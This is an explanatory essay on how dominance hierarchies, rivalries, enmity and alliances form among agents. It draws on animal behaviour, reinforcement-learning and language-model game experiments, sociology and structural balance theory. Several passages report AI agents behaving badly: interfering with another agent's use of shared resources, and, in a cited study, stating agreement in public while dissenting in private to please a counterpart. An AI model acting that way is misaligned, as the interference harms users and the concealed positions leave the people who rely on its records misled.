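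A cue outside the agents can also decide which one yields. The biologist John Maynard Smith used a version of this game to explain why animals often settle contests without a dangerous fight. In one of his conventions, the owner of a territory plays hawk and the intruder plays dove. With the payoffs above, an intruder that fights gets −10 instead of −2, and an owner that gives way gets 0 instead of 5, so neither gains by breaking the convention. By the same arithmetic, the reverse rule, in which owners always give way to intruders, would be just as stable. Ownership works as a cue because both animals can see which of them is the owner, even if ownership has no connection with strength.

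Under such a convention, the same animal plays hawk when it is the owner and dove when it is not. If each is the owner half the time, both average a payoff of 1.5. Because each would yield to any owner, this deference is not a relation between two particular agents. A shared rule of this kind could settle many disputes between AI agents over machines and files, but the agents in *ClashBench* did not reliably follow one and often interfered with an incumbent's use of a resource.

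Past fights can decide who yields even without a cue. Biologists call it a winner effect when winning a fight makes an animal more likely to win the next one, including against a new opponent, and a loser effect when a defeat makes further defeats more likely. Rachum and colleagues also mention bystander effects, in which a fight changes the behaviour of animals that watched it. All three can turn one lucky result into a lasting rank, because the outcome of a fight between two animals affects how each fares against the rest of the group.

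### A pecking order among learning agents

Rachum and colleagues tested whether such ranks form among reinforcement-learning agents not programmed to seek them. Earlier simulations of animal groups, such as DomWorld, gave each agent fixed rules for when to attack or flee. In this study, six agents used a standard learning algorithm and received only the payoffs above. In each episode, the program divided them into three random pairs, and each pair played one round. Each agent saw only its opponent's index number. Each had its own neural network, which the algorithm updated after every 512 episodes.

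These agents could not take turns, because that requires some way to tell whose turn it is, such as a memory of the last round or a count of the rounds so far. An agent that sees only "opponent 3" has the same information every time it meets opponent 3, so its probability of playing hawk stays the same between updates. The agents therefore could not reach the fair arrangement in which both average 1.5, and only fixed roles could give them the same joint payoff.

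The researchers measured aggressiveness, the proportion of rounds in which an agent plays hawk, and rapport, the absolute difference between two agents' aggressiveness towards each other. If A plays hawk in 95% of its meetings with B, and B in 5%, their rapport is 0.90. Two agents at the mixed equilibrium would have a rapport of zero. High rapport therefore indicates a one-sided relation, not a friendly one. The researchers classed a pair as a dominance relationship if its rapport exceeded 0.55.

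Rachum and colleagues report in a shorter version of the paper that all 300 populations settled into a hierarchy. Each agent played hawk against its subordinates and dove against its superiors, so the agents' overall aggressiveness converged on roughly evenly spaced levels. For example, an agent that dominated three of its five opponents played hawk in about three-fifths of its rounds.

The agents' ranks varied from one population to the next. The 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies, and the most common ones each appeared in only three populations. Of the 248, 17 contained cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The other 231 were linear, with every agent dominating all those below it.

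Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies, of which only 6! = 720, or 2.2%, are linear. If each pair had been settled by an independent coin toss, nearly all the hierarchies would have contained cycles. The result between two agents must therefore have been linked to how each behaved towards the others. One possible explanation is that each agent used a single network for all its opponents, so success against one could make it more aggressive towards the next, much like a winner effect. Another is that some agents started out more aggressive by chance. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

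The variety is also about what chance would produce, since 300 random draws from the 720 linear orders would give around 245 different ones. No agent's index number seems to have given it a built-in advantage, and the training history of each population determined who dominated whom.

The hierarchies were less stable in preliminary experiments with higher learning rates. Agents appeared to settle at one rank for some generations and then move to another. Biologists observe similar rank changes in animal groups.

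### Recognition and newcomers

To test whether the hierarchy depended on agents recognising one another, Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's index with a random number in 0% to 100% of episodes, in steps of 10%, and trained ten populations at each step. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the higher the rapport. Since the researchers changed only this information, the result is good evidence that recognition helps dominance relationships to form.

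However, rapport alone does not prove recognition. With these payoffs, six agents that cannot tell their opponents apart could still settle into two permanent hawks and four permanent doves, because none would gain by switching. Each hawk meets a dove four times out of five and averages 2 points, but would average −0.4 as a dove. Each dove meets a hawk two times out of five and averages −0.8, but would average −1 as a hawk. Every hawk–dove pair would have the maximum rapport of 1, even though each agent behaved the same way towards everyone. A full hierarchy requires agents to tell their opponents apart, because an agent in the middle must play hawk against some and dove against others.

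Recognition also allowed a hierarchy to outlast most of its members. The researchers trained ten populations until each had a hierarchy, then replaced some or all of the agents with untrained ones that took over their index numbers. They did this 30 times for each population, keeping between zero and four experienced agents, and compared the relations among the untrained agents with those in the original population. With only two experienced agents, the four newcomers reproduced their predecessors' relations with a median fidelity of 80%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

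Experienced agents could pass on relations they were not part of. Rachum and colleagues point out that each agent has learned part of the hierarchy and enforces it, since a subordinate that plays hawk against its superior usually leaves both with −10. Suppose both experienced agents yield to newcomer A and play hawk against newcomer B. A learns to be aggressive and B learns to yield, and these habits may carry over when A and B meet. This could work only if one newcomer's place in the old order is above an experienced agent and the other's is below that same agent. With two experienced agents at random ranks, that applies to half of the newcomer pairs on average. If each of the other pairs has an even chance of matching the old order, the expected fidelity is 75%, close to the reported figure.

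### Hens, mice and the limits of a simple game

The researchers compared their agents with 14 captive groups of four white Leghorn hens, which biologists had observed for two days. Among both agents and hens, aggressiveness fell steadily from the top rank to the bottom, individuals tended to keep their positions, and different groups arrived at different orders. The researchers made the comparison by eye, and the two studies used considerably different methods. Hens also differ in size and strength, so a hen's rank may partly reflect her ability to win a fight.

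In a second comparison, which used 20 groups of 12 male mice, the highest and lowest ranks were the least likely to belong to a cycle among both mice and agents. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears, because Rachum and colleagues chose the learning rate that made the agents most like the mice. The pattern is also easy to produce, since an agent in the middle of an order has neighbours on both sides with which to form a cycle.

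The payoffs explain much of the outcome. They leave each pair of agents with only two stable arrangements, one the reverse of the other, so some kind of dominance was likely from the start. The interaction determined which agent dominated in each pair and how the pairs fitted together into a mostly linear order. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that learning agents seek status for its own sake.

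Agents in real conflicts can also split a resource, wait, negotiate, appeal to a user or find another machine, and they may have to give something up to defend a dominant position. In Chicken Coop, the researchers' game, agents give up nothing to hold a high rank and have no shared task. Each episode also ends after one round, so an agent has no incentive to resist now to change its opponent's later behaviour. Rachum and colleagues suggest testing algorithms that take the other agents' learning into account, which might produce agents that work to raise their own rank.

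### Copies of a language model in a single meeting

The agents in Chicken Coop started with separate networks, whereas copies of a language model share all their weights. The copies can behave differently only because of differences in the text they receive or randomness in how they generate words. If two copies get the same text and each plays dove with probability p, they end up in different roles with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

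In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in teams that could not communicate. In one task, two copies had ten steps to collect eight balls, and a ball counted only if exactly one of them chose it. When the researchers removed randomness from the output, the copies never finished. Both picked the same ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels did not specify which balls each should take. Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped somewhat, although the predictions were only about 30% accurate when the agents needed to choose different targets, compared with over 90% when they needed to choose the same one.

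The most effective prompt asked each agent to work out a division of labour from the scene and then take the part that matched its role. Across all the tasks in this environment, success rose from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6% with this prompt. The agents could now use the label as a cue, as animals use ownership. These agents shared a goal, so the result shows that they could split roles, but not whether a rival would accept the worse one.

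*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did include conflicting interests. Thirteen models played single rounds of Chicken and six other types of game against copies of themselves, and were told so. A score of 0 meant they did as well together as in the symmetric equilibrium, mixed or otherwise, with the lowest joint payoff, and 1 meant the best joint result. In Chicken, most open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored close to 0, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

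Copies can score high in Chicken without taking different roles, because in some versions the best joint result is for both to swerve. Anti-coordination games, where both players gain by choosing different actions, are a clearer test of whether roles differ. In these games, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, near the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna again scored at least 0.86. Copies with identical information could not have done so well, so there must have been some difference in what they were given. The experiment made one copy Player 1 and the other Player 2, which may have been enough, though Sinishaw and colleagues say the copies had no such index to break the tie.

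Knowing that they are similar does not help two agents settle which of them yields, either. According to the theory in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), enough similarity can make cooperation the only symmetric equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma, meaning the only equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. But in the paper's example of Chicken, the only symmetric equilibrium has each player swerve with some probability.

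Explicitly telling two copies of a model which one ranks higher can make one defer more than the other. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), pairs of models rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could revise their own. When the prompt described two copies of GPT-4.1 nano as equals, they moved towards each other's ratings at nearly the same rate, 42.5% and 44.1%. When it made one a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, the senior deferred in 24.1% of trials and the junior in 59.2%. In a pilot study that described only the models' credentials, the gap was just 6 points. Barkett concludes that the models were following instructions about whose judgement should count more, and were not responding to status as people do.

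A difference in capability did not create a clear hierarchy by itself. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and described them as equals, they deferred in 75.7% and 77.9% of trials, respectively. The roles in this study came from the prompt, and the agents had no shared memory from which a rank could have developed.

### Taking turns over repeated rounds

Language-model agents that can see earlier rounds have a way to know whose turn it is, which the agents in Chicken Coop lacked. The usual test is the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), the players receive 10 and 7 points if both choose football, 7 and 10 if both choose ballet, and nothing if they choose differently. Like Chicken, the game has two stable outcomes,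 each favouring a different player. Alternating between them gives each player an average of 8.5 points, and people often arrive at this solution.

In ten rounds of a coordination game with a program that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time. The two matched in half of the rounds, so GPT-4 averaged 5 points instead of the 8.5 it would have earned by alternating too. Changing the labels, the payoffs or the story made no difference. Yet when asked to predict the program's moves, GPT-4 did so correctly from round five onwards. When Akata and colleagues had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in round five. In an experiment with 195 people, this version of GPT-4 coordinated with its human partners more often than the unmodified version did, and its partners also scored higher.

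When two copies of GPT-4 both predicted first, they matched in all ten rounds, but they always chose Player 1's preferred option instead of taking turns. Player 1 received 10 points per round and Player 2 received 7. Without the prediction step, they matched in only 60% of rounds. Correct predictions can preserve an unequal arrangement as easily as a fair one, because an agent does best by giving in when it expects its partner to insist and by insisting when it expects its partner to give in.

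Other models coordinate better or worse, but a high coordination rate does not show which agent is yielding. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, while pairs of Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026), two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played the game for at least 200 rounds, and their choices always matched in rounds 190 to 200. A pair would get a perfect score on this measure whether the agents took turns getting their preferred outcome or the same agent got its way every time.

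Kang then described a particular cooperative pattern in the prompt and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. Copies that inferred the opponent's whole strategy and simulated the rounds ahead always played the prescribed actions in those late rounds, while copies that chose directly or predicted only the next move never did. This is evidence that planning helps agents keep to an arrangement, but it doesn't show that they would have invented one, since the prompt supplied the pattern.

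None of these experiments directly matched Chicken Coop by having several language-model agents play Chicken repeatedly against opponents they could recognise. The closest result comes from the two GPT-4 copies, one of which got its way for all ten rounds, possibly because of its player number. Swapping the numbers halfway through a game would help to show why. If the advantage moved with the number, the copies would be following a convention, but if the same copy kept it, a relation formed through their shared history would be the likelier explanation.

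## Sociological accounts of enemies, rivals and friends

Payoffs often allow several stable arrangements between two agents. Sociologists study how people come to expect one of these arrangements, and how that expectation shapes what they do.

### How habits become expectations

In *The Social Construction of Reality*, the sociologists Berger and Luckmann (1966) imagine two strangers, A and B, who come from entirely different societies and share no rules for dealing with each other. Each already has habits, because routines save the effort of deciding afresh. When A sees B do the same thing several times, A attributes a motive to B and expects both the motive and the action to recur. A also assumes that B is forming expectations about A in the same way. Both act on these expectations and so begin to play roles towards each other.

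The main gain is that each can predict what the other will do. B's actions no longer surprise or alarm A, and the two can divide their work and attend to new problems.

Agents can form expectations of each other without liking each other or cooperating. Suppose coding agent B has twice kept a shared machine overnight. Agent A may conclude that B always holds on to machines and start booking them early. B then finds the machines taken and concludes that A hoards them, so each has given the other good reason for its expectation.

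Two people who make such an arrangement can still change it, because they remember making it. It becomes harder to change when they pass it on to their children. The children see the routine as how things are done, and the parents come to believe this too by repeating it. Berger and Luckmann add that people are more likely to break rules that others made for them, so sanctions become necessary with the second generation. The newcomers in Chicken Coop also took over an order they had not made, but they learned it from the payoffs of their own encounters, without anyone explaining it to them.

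Predicting somebody who is also predicting you requires a further ability, which the philosopher George Herbert Mead called taking the role of the other. *Mind Self and Society* distinguishes play, in which a child takes one role at a time, such as a teacher and then a policeman, from games. In a game such as baseball, the child must know what all the other players expect of one another. Mead called this organised set of expectations the generalized other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*, the book was compiled from student notes and unpublished manuscripts after Mead's death, so the wording is not always his.

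Seeing a situation from another's side does not make anyone kinder. Wendt (1999) points out in *Social Theory of International Politics* that enemies take each other's perspective as much as friends do. The two GPT-4 copies, for example, predicted each other's moves and still settled on an unequal arrangement.

### Conflict as a relation with rules

In *The Sociology of Conflict*, the sociologist Georg Simmel (1904) treats conflict as a social relation. He contrasts both conflict and cooperation with indifference, in which people have nothing to do with each other. In his view, a murderous robber and his victim come close to having no relation, since the robber treats the victim as if he did not exist. But as soon as either side holds back any violence, Simmel sees a social bond between them, even if it consists only of restraint. He cites Kant's argument that a war without limits must become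 a war of extermination, because assassination and treachery destroy the trust both sides would need to make peace.

Shared rules can also let opponents fight more fiercely. The parties to a lawsuit can press their claims relentlessly and without pity because both accept the court's procedures. People who play a game for worthless counters also have to agree on the rules before they can compete.

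In *Soziologie der Konkurrenz*, first published in 1903, Simmel (2008) treats competition as a special kind of struggle in which the competitors try to outperform each other and a third person, usually a customer, benefits. Two coding agents that each try to write the faster program for the same user are competing in this sense. If one corrupts the other's files, they are in direct conflict, and the user gains nothing. In *Pure conflict and pure competition*, Preuß (2024) notes that Simmel reserves the term "pure competition" for cases without such conflict.

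Competition for an impersonal prize can turn into personal conflict, because fighting may produce hatred as well as result from it. Simmel thought that people find it useful to hate an opponent because hatred gives them energy for the struggle.

### Enemy, rival and friend

Wendt applies similar ideas to states, which have no government above them. He distinguishes three roles by the violence each side expects from the other.

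| Role | What one expects of the other | What the role permits | How one plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | It denies one's right to exist and will not willingly limit its violence | Any means, including striking first | For the worst case, with a short horizon and close attention to relative strength |
| Rival | It accepts one's right to exist but may use force in a dispute | Force within limits, without conquest | With a longer horizon, and with some tolerance for gains that favour the other |
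| Friend | It will settle disputes without force and help against outsiders | Negotiation, arbitration and courts, without threats of war | As a team, treating the other's strength as an asset |

Rivals may fight as many wars as enemies do, but they fight over territory or advantage and do not try to eliminate each other. Friends expect their relation to continue indefinitely, whereas an alliance ends with the threat that produced it. A partner in a repeated game cooperates conditionally, and so is closer to Wendt's ally than to his friend.

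An agent that sees its opponent as an enemy may expect their interaction to end soon, which can remove its reason to cooperate. Suppose each agent gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The threat of permanent retaliation then sustains cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. If an agent believes that its opponent has a 75% chance of disabling it before the next round, whatever it does now, it puts the chance of another round at 1/4 and does better by defecting, even though the payoffs in each round haven't changed.

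Wendt's rival is quite different from a player with a rival strategy, which never earns less than its opponent. Wendt's rivals can tolerate falling behind, because losing a contest does not threaten their survival. A rival strategy sets no limit on the harm to the other player. Because it is defined by relative payoff, it resembles Wendt's enemy more than his rival, although an extortionate player does need its opponent to keep playing.

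The sociologist David Strang, whom Wendt cites, found that since 1415 states that European powers recognised as sovereign have survived at a much higher rate than states they did not recognise. This is some evidence that recognition restrains states. Strength could explain part of the difference, because European powers may have recognised the states they could not easily conquer. But Wendt observes that Singapore and Monaco flourish today although they are much weaker, in relative terms, than the Aztecs or Incas were.

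### How a first gesture creates a role

Wendt also describes how two actors who share no ideas about each other, whom he calls Ego and Alter, could arrive at one of these roles.

1. Ego acts on its own idea of the situation. The action signals which role Ego wants for itself and which role it is giving Alter.
2. Alter interprets the action, relying partly on its own prior ideas because many readings are possible.
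3. Alter responds, and its response signals a pair of roles in the same way.
4. Ego interprets the response and prepares its next move.

As Ego and Alter repeat these steps, they develop a shared understanding of what they are to each other. If Ego starts by disregarding Alter's needs, Alter may conclude that it doesn't matter to Ego and begin to look after only itself. Ego then takes this selfishness as confirmation that it was right about Alter. Between software agents, the second step, in which Alter interprets Ego's action, is especially prone to error, because a routine clean-up that deletes a file can look like sabotage.

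Enmity tends to become mutual. Two enemies have the same role, unlike a teacher and a student, because a state that expects an unlimited attack prepares to fight without limits itself. If one side sees a rival and the other sees an enemy, Wendt expects both to become enemies quickly.

The stronger side has more influence on which understanding prevails, since it can reward the responses it wants and punish other responses. Hostility can also spread beyond the original pair. Once enough members of a system treat one another as enemies, they begin to treat every other member as an enemy just for belonging to it.

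### Force, self-interest and legitimacy

An actor may keep to a role because others force it to, because doing so serves its interests, or because it regards the role's rules as legitimate. Wendt illustrates the difference by asking why the United States does not conquer the Bahamas. He thinks most states accept one another's sovereignty as legitimate, so conquest is not among the options they consider. Force does not explain the restraint, since probably no state could prevent the conquest. Self-interest is a more plausible explanation, because conquest would damage America's reputation and bring little that it cannot already get through economic dominance, but Wendt doubts that American policymakers have ever made this calculation.

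Why an actor follows a rule affects how long it will keep following it. An actor that is forced to comply stops once the pressure lifts, and one that complies out of self-interest stops when complying does it more harm than good. A role is much harder to change when actors see it as legitimate, even if the role is hostile. Some scholars suggest that the American and Soviet militaries had a common interest in prolonging the Cold War, because each benefited from having the other as an enemy. Wendt expects enmity to be most resilient when states have come to define themselves by it.

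Even so, Wendt argues that four factors can move states from one role to another: interdependence, a common fate, growing similarity and self-restraint.

### Rattlers and Eagles

In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and colleagues provoked hostility between two groups of boys, then used a common fate to reconcile them. They chose 22 eleven-year-olds from similar backgrounds who did not know one another and brought them to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. For about a week, the two groups lived apart, developed their own customs, and named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles.

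The researchers then announced a tournament with prizes only for the winning group. The boys traded insults, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, and the groups raided each other's cabins. When asked afterwards to name their friends, the Rattlers chose an Eagle only 6.4% of the time, and the Eagles chose a Rattler 7.5% of the time.

Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not end the hostility. Sherif's team then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, including a failed water supply and a stalled truck that the boys had to pull with a rope. After several of these tasks, the share of friends who came from the other group rose to 36.4% among the Rattlers and 23.2% among the Eagles.

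The prizes explain why the boys competed but not why they burned a flag, which won them nothing. This fits Simmel's view that hatred can grow out of a contest. However, the study covered a single camp and had no comparison group without a tournament, so it cannot show how much the competition contributed to the hostility.

In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist and writer Gina Perry argues from archives and interviews that Sherif's staff encouraged the hostility. She also describes a camp that Sherif had run the year before and then abandoned, where the boys had made friends before the staff divided them into groups. When the staff secretly damaged the boys' belongings to start a quarrel, the boys began to suspect the adults, and the groups did not become enemies. Competition over a prize therefore does not reliably produce enmity, and earlier friendships may prevent it.

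### What turns a competitor into a rival

The psychologist Gavin Kilduff and colleagues treat rivalry as a relation in which a contest matters more to the competitors than its objective stakes justify, because of who the opponent is. In *The Psychology of Rivalry* (2010), Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw asked student sports journalists at American universities to rate their basketball team's rivalry with each other team in its league. The particular pair of teams explained much of the variation in the ratings. Rivalry was stronger between teams that were near each other, were similar in status, and had a long history of evenly matched games.

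Rivalry can increase effort. Kilduff (2014), in *Driven to Win*, analysed race results from members of a running club and found that they ran about five seconds per kilometre faster when a rival took part. These were ordinary races, so runners may also have prepared harder for the ones their rivals entered.

Rivalry can also encourage misconduct. *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) reports that referees in Italy's top football league gave more yellow and red cards in matches between rivals, though hostile crowds could have contributed. In the paper's experiments, people who had recalled a personal rival were more willing to endorse deceptive bargaining tactics than people who had recalled another competitor. The experiments are better evidence that rivalry itself was the cause, although endorsing a tactic is not the same as using it. Together, the results suggest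 that rivalry can make people less careful about the limits that Wendt's rivals observe.

### What carries over to AI agents

In these accounts, an agent must recognise a particular other, remember what it did and share some categories for describing it. The agent can recognise the other by a name or index number and keep the history in a log or stored memory. It must also survive long enough to use them. Wendt notes that states can develop a shared understanding of enmity partly because they are hard to destroy. If an enemy shuts down a software agent at their first meeting, the agent learns nothing from the encounter unless an operator restarts it with its memory intact.

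Language models share categories before they interact, because they have learned from human writing how enemies, rivals and friends behave. Berger and Luckmann similarly remark that an American stranded on an island would probably know the story of Robinson Crusoe, and so would meet a stranger there with preconceptions. Because language models can easily take up familiar roles, it is hard to show that a role developed through their own interaction.

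Some relations can form without shared categories. The agents in Chicken Coop had no words for rank but still formed dominance relationships. Shared categories matter more for telling an enemy from a rival, because the difference depends on what the other agent would refrain from doing.

It is much less certain that an AI agent can internalise a duty. Wendt distinguishes simple learning, in which an actor finds better ways to get what it wants, from complex learning, in which it comes to want something different. An agent with fixed weights can do simple learning by consulting its memory, but a change in that memory is weak evidence that its goals have changed. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the final rounds of Affonso's experiments, which could reflect a sense of duty or a habit from training.

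### Two clans in a simulated village

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, tested a theory by the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong on language-model agents. Fei described rural society as a set of circles around each person, with obligations that weaken from close kin outwards to strangers. The simulated village had 18 agents: two clans of six, and six agents without family ties. They produced three resources over 30 rounds. In each round they discussed and proposed ways to divide the labour, chose their own work and shared the pooled output. Every agent also rated the others from 1 to 5 for trust and closeness, and the program used these ratings to group agents into communities.

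When all the agents had the same skills, 34.2% of proposals stayed within a clan and 6.9% went from one clan to the other. If agents had addressed each other at random, 23.5% would have gone between clans. That 23.5% would be somewhat lower if the total includes plans agents made for themselves, as the paper's definitions suggest.

Avoidance is weaker than hostility. The village had no sanctions or institutions for resolving conflict, and the measure counts only proposals about work, so it cannot distinguish a clan that agents opposed from one they ignored. Simmel would not count indifference as a relation.

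The design also supplied the roles. The prompts gave agents their clan membership, and the planning prompt described each agent's ratings as "encoding allies, neutral agents, and adversaries". The interaction could influence which agents fell into each category, but the researchers set the categories and the rules for raising and lowering the ratings.

Ji and colleagues then removed the components that handled emotion, moral judgement and social identity. Proposals between the clans fell further, from 6.9% to 0.7% with DeepSeek-V3, while agents made more plans for themselves. These components are therefore unlikely to have caused the distance between the clans. They report the same pattern across three models, but their main comparison gives identical figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on every numerical measure. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical figures by chance,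 so their agreement is doubtful evidence.

Production needs may also have weakened the influence of clan ties. In the main analysis with equal skills, clan members who rated the others in their community higher on trust and closeness also had more influence over others' work. This link disappeared when each group specialised in a different resource. But a second analysis of DeepSeek-V3 with equal skills found no significant link either, so the difference may depend on the statistical method.

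### Agreement in public and dissent in private

A role can change what an agent says without changing the position it takes elsewhere. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) assigned relations to pairs of agents and compared their public statements with statements the agents believed were confidential. The scenarios involved a promotion, endorsing a bill and submitting a manuscript. Each gave the two agents different responsibilities and reasons to disagree, but no instruction to persuade each other or reach agreement.

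Both agents in a pair used the same model. In each of five rounds, each agent first answered a survey and made a statement off the record, then answered the survey again and made a statement in public. The other agent saw only the public statement. The researchers ran each of ten models five times in every combination of three scenarios and five conditions, for 750 runs in total.

In the baseline condition, the agents had only their assigned roles. Two conditions added a shared past or an expected future that strengthened each agent's own position. In the other two, one agent stood to gain by visibly agreeing with its counterpart or to lose by disagreeing, for example because it would later depend on the counterpart.

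With only the assigned roles, that agent took different positions in public and in private about 3% of the time. The rate rose to roughly 40% when it had a reason to please the other agent. Extra context that strengthened the agents' own positions had no comparable effect, so a longer social description cannot explain the increase. The fixed order of private and public statements cannot explain it either, because it was the same in every condition.

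The average conceals large differences between models. The table shows how often the targeted agent's public and private positions differed.

| Model | Assigned roles only | Past reason to agree | Future reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

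In some of the private statements, agents said they had agreed publicly because of a risk to their career or an obligation to a sponsor. In Wendt's terms, this looks more like self-interest than acceptance of the other's authority. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the private statements as the models' real beliefs, since a promise of confidentiality is also part of a prompt and may encourage the models to display dissent.

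The researchers assigned these relations, so the experiment does not show that deference can emerge through interaction. However, it shows that a record of public messages can badly misrepresent an agent's private position. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reason to agree, it took one side in public and the opposite side in private in more than nine out of ten turns, and its counterpart saw only the agreement.

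## Alliances and camps among three or more agents

As the game of Matching showed, two agents can gain together at a third's expense even if the payoffs add up to a fixed total. Their alliance is fragile because either ally may do better still by joining the agent they shut out.

### Why allies are tempted to switch sides

When any two of three agents can impose a division of a prize, no division is stable. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and A and B agree to take half each. C, left with nothing, can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, so A and C both gain by dropping B. B can then offer C 0.5, and the bidding can continue indefinitely. A stable division would have to give every pair at least 1 in total, since a pair with less could take the whole prize and split it so that both gain. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 3, but they can only add up to 2, because each agent's share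 is counted twice.

Two agents may fail to ally even if the third never makes a counter-offer. Hughes and colleagues call this problem the alliance dilemma. They fix the third player's policy and examine the resulting game between the other two. That game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation (R) gives each player a higher payoff than mutual defection (P) or cooperating alone (S), yet each still has a reason to defect. The reason may be greed, if defecting against a cooperator (T) gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation (T > R), or fear, if cooperating alone gives a lower payoff than mutual defection (P > S).

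Both kinds occur in very simple games. The player who differs from the other two gets nothing in Matching and the whole prize in Odd One Out. In both games, three identical choices give each player a third of the prize. If one player always chooses action 0, the other two cooperate by both choosing 1 in Matching and both choosing 0 in Odd One Out.

| Game between the other two | R | T | P | S | Reason to defect |
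|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | Fear |
| Odd One Out | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Greed |

Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games at random and tried 11 policies for the stubborn player in each. They found an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games, and dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was predictable.

Simple learning makes the problem worse. In Matching, two learners that adjusted their policies to their own rewards learned to copy the stubborn player from almost any starting point, and got 1/3 each instead of 1/2. In Odd One Out, both learned never to match the stubborn player, which gave it the whole prize. They could have averaged 3/8 each by matching it three-quarters of the time.

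### Balanced and unbalanced triads

Existing friendships and enmities can also influence who sides with whom. In 1946, the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that two people become friends if they share an attitude towards a third party, and enemies if their attitudes differ. Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary later turned this idea into a theory of networks. In their theory, each tie is positive (+1) or negative (−1), and a group of three, or triad, is balanced if the product of its three ties is positive. Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) trace the theory's history in *Structural balance in complex networks*.

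| Ties | Product | Balanced? | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | + | Yes | Three friends |
| + − − | + | Yes | Two friends with a common enemy |
| + + − | − | No | Two enemies with a common friend |
| − − − | − | No | Three mutual enemies |

A negative tie can stand for any unfriendly relation, so the theory does not separate rivals from enemies.

*Analysis of a Continuous-time Model of Structural Balance* (Marvel, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2010) explains why the two unbalanced types tend to change. An agent whose two friends dislike each other may try to reconcile them, or each friend may urge it to drop the other. Among three mutual enemies, any two have an incentive to join forces against the third.

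Cartwright and Harary proved that these rules for triads determine the shape of the whole network. If every pair of agents has a tie and every triad is balanced, the agents form either one group of friends or two camps, with only positive ties inside each camp and only negative ties between them. To see why, pick any agent A. Put A and its friends in one camp and A's enemies in the other, then consider two further agents:

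- If both are A's friends, their ties to A multiply to +1, so the tie between them must be positive.
- If both are A's enemies, their ties to A also multiply to +1, so the tie between them must again be positive.
- If one is a friend and the other an enemy, their ties to A multiply to −1, so the tie between them must be negative.

This covers every remaining tie. The converse also holds, because any three agents from two such camps are either all in one camp (+ + +) or split two to one (+ − −).

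Balance is rare among the possible sign patterns in larger groups. The ties among six agents can form 32,768 patterns of positive and negative signs, but only 32 of them, about one in a thousand, are balanced. Each balanced pattern corresponds to one way of dividing the agents into at most two camps. A balanced network is not necessarily peaceful, because the theorem allows two camps at war as well as universal friendship.

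In 1967, the sociologist James Davis proposed a weaker version that also accepts three mutual enemies. It forbids only the triad of two enemies with a common friend, so a friend's friend is always a friend. Each agent and its friends form a group with negative ties to everyone else, and there can be any number of groups. This version suits agents that cannot make a deal against a common enemy.

### From single ties to two camps

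The theorem describes what a balanced network looks like but not how one develops. Krzysztof Kułakowski and colleagues proposed the equation

dX/dt = X²,

where X is a table of numbers and its entry xᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between agents i and j, positive for friendliness and negative for hostility. For a single tie, the equation becomes

dxᵢⱼ/dt = Σₖ xᵢₖxₖⱼ.

If i and j feel the same way about agent k, the product for k is positive and draws them together. If they disagree about k, the product is negative and pushes them apart.

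Suppose A has a strong friendship with B (0.8) and a weaker one with C (0.4), while B and C are hostile (−0.6). If the entries for each agent's tie to itself start at zero, the initial rates of change are:

- A–B: 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24
- A–C: 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48
- B–C: 0.8 × 0.4 = +0.32

After a short time step of 0.1 at these rates, the ties are 0.776, 0.352 and −0.568. The weaker friendship is losing strength fastest. Marvel and colleagues solved the equation exactly, as X(t) = X(0)[I − tX(0)]⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. In this example, their solution gives:

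| Time | A–B | A–C | B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.21 | −0.58 |
| 1.0 | 2.50 | −0.36 | −1.25 |

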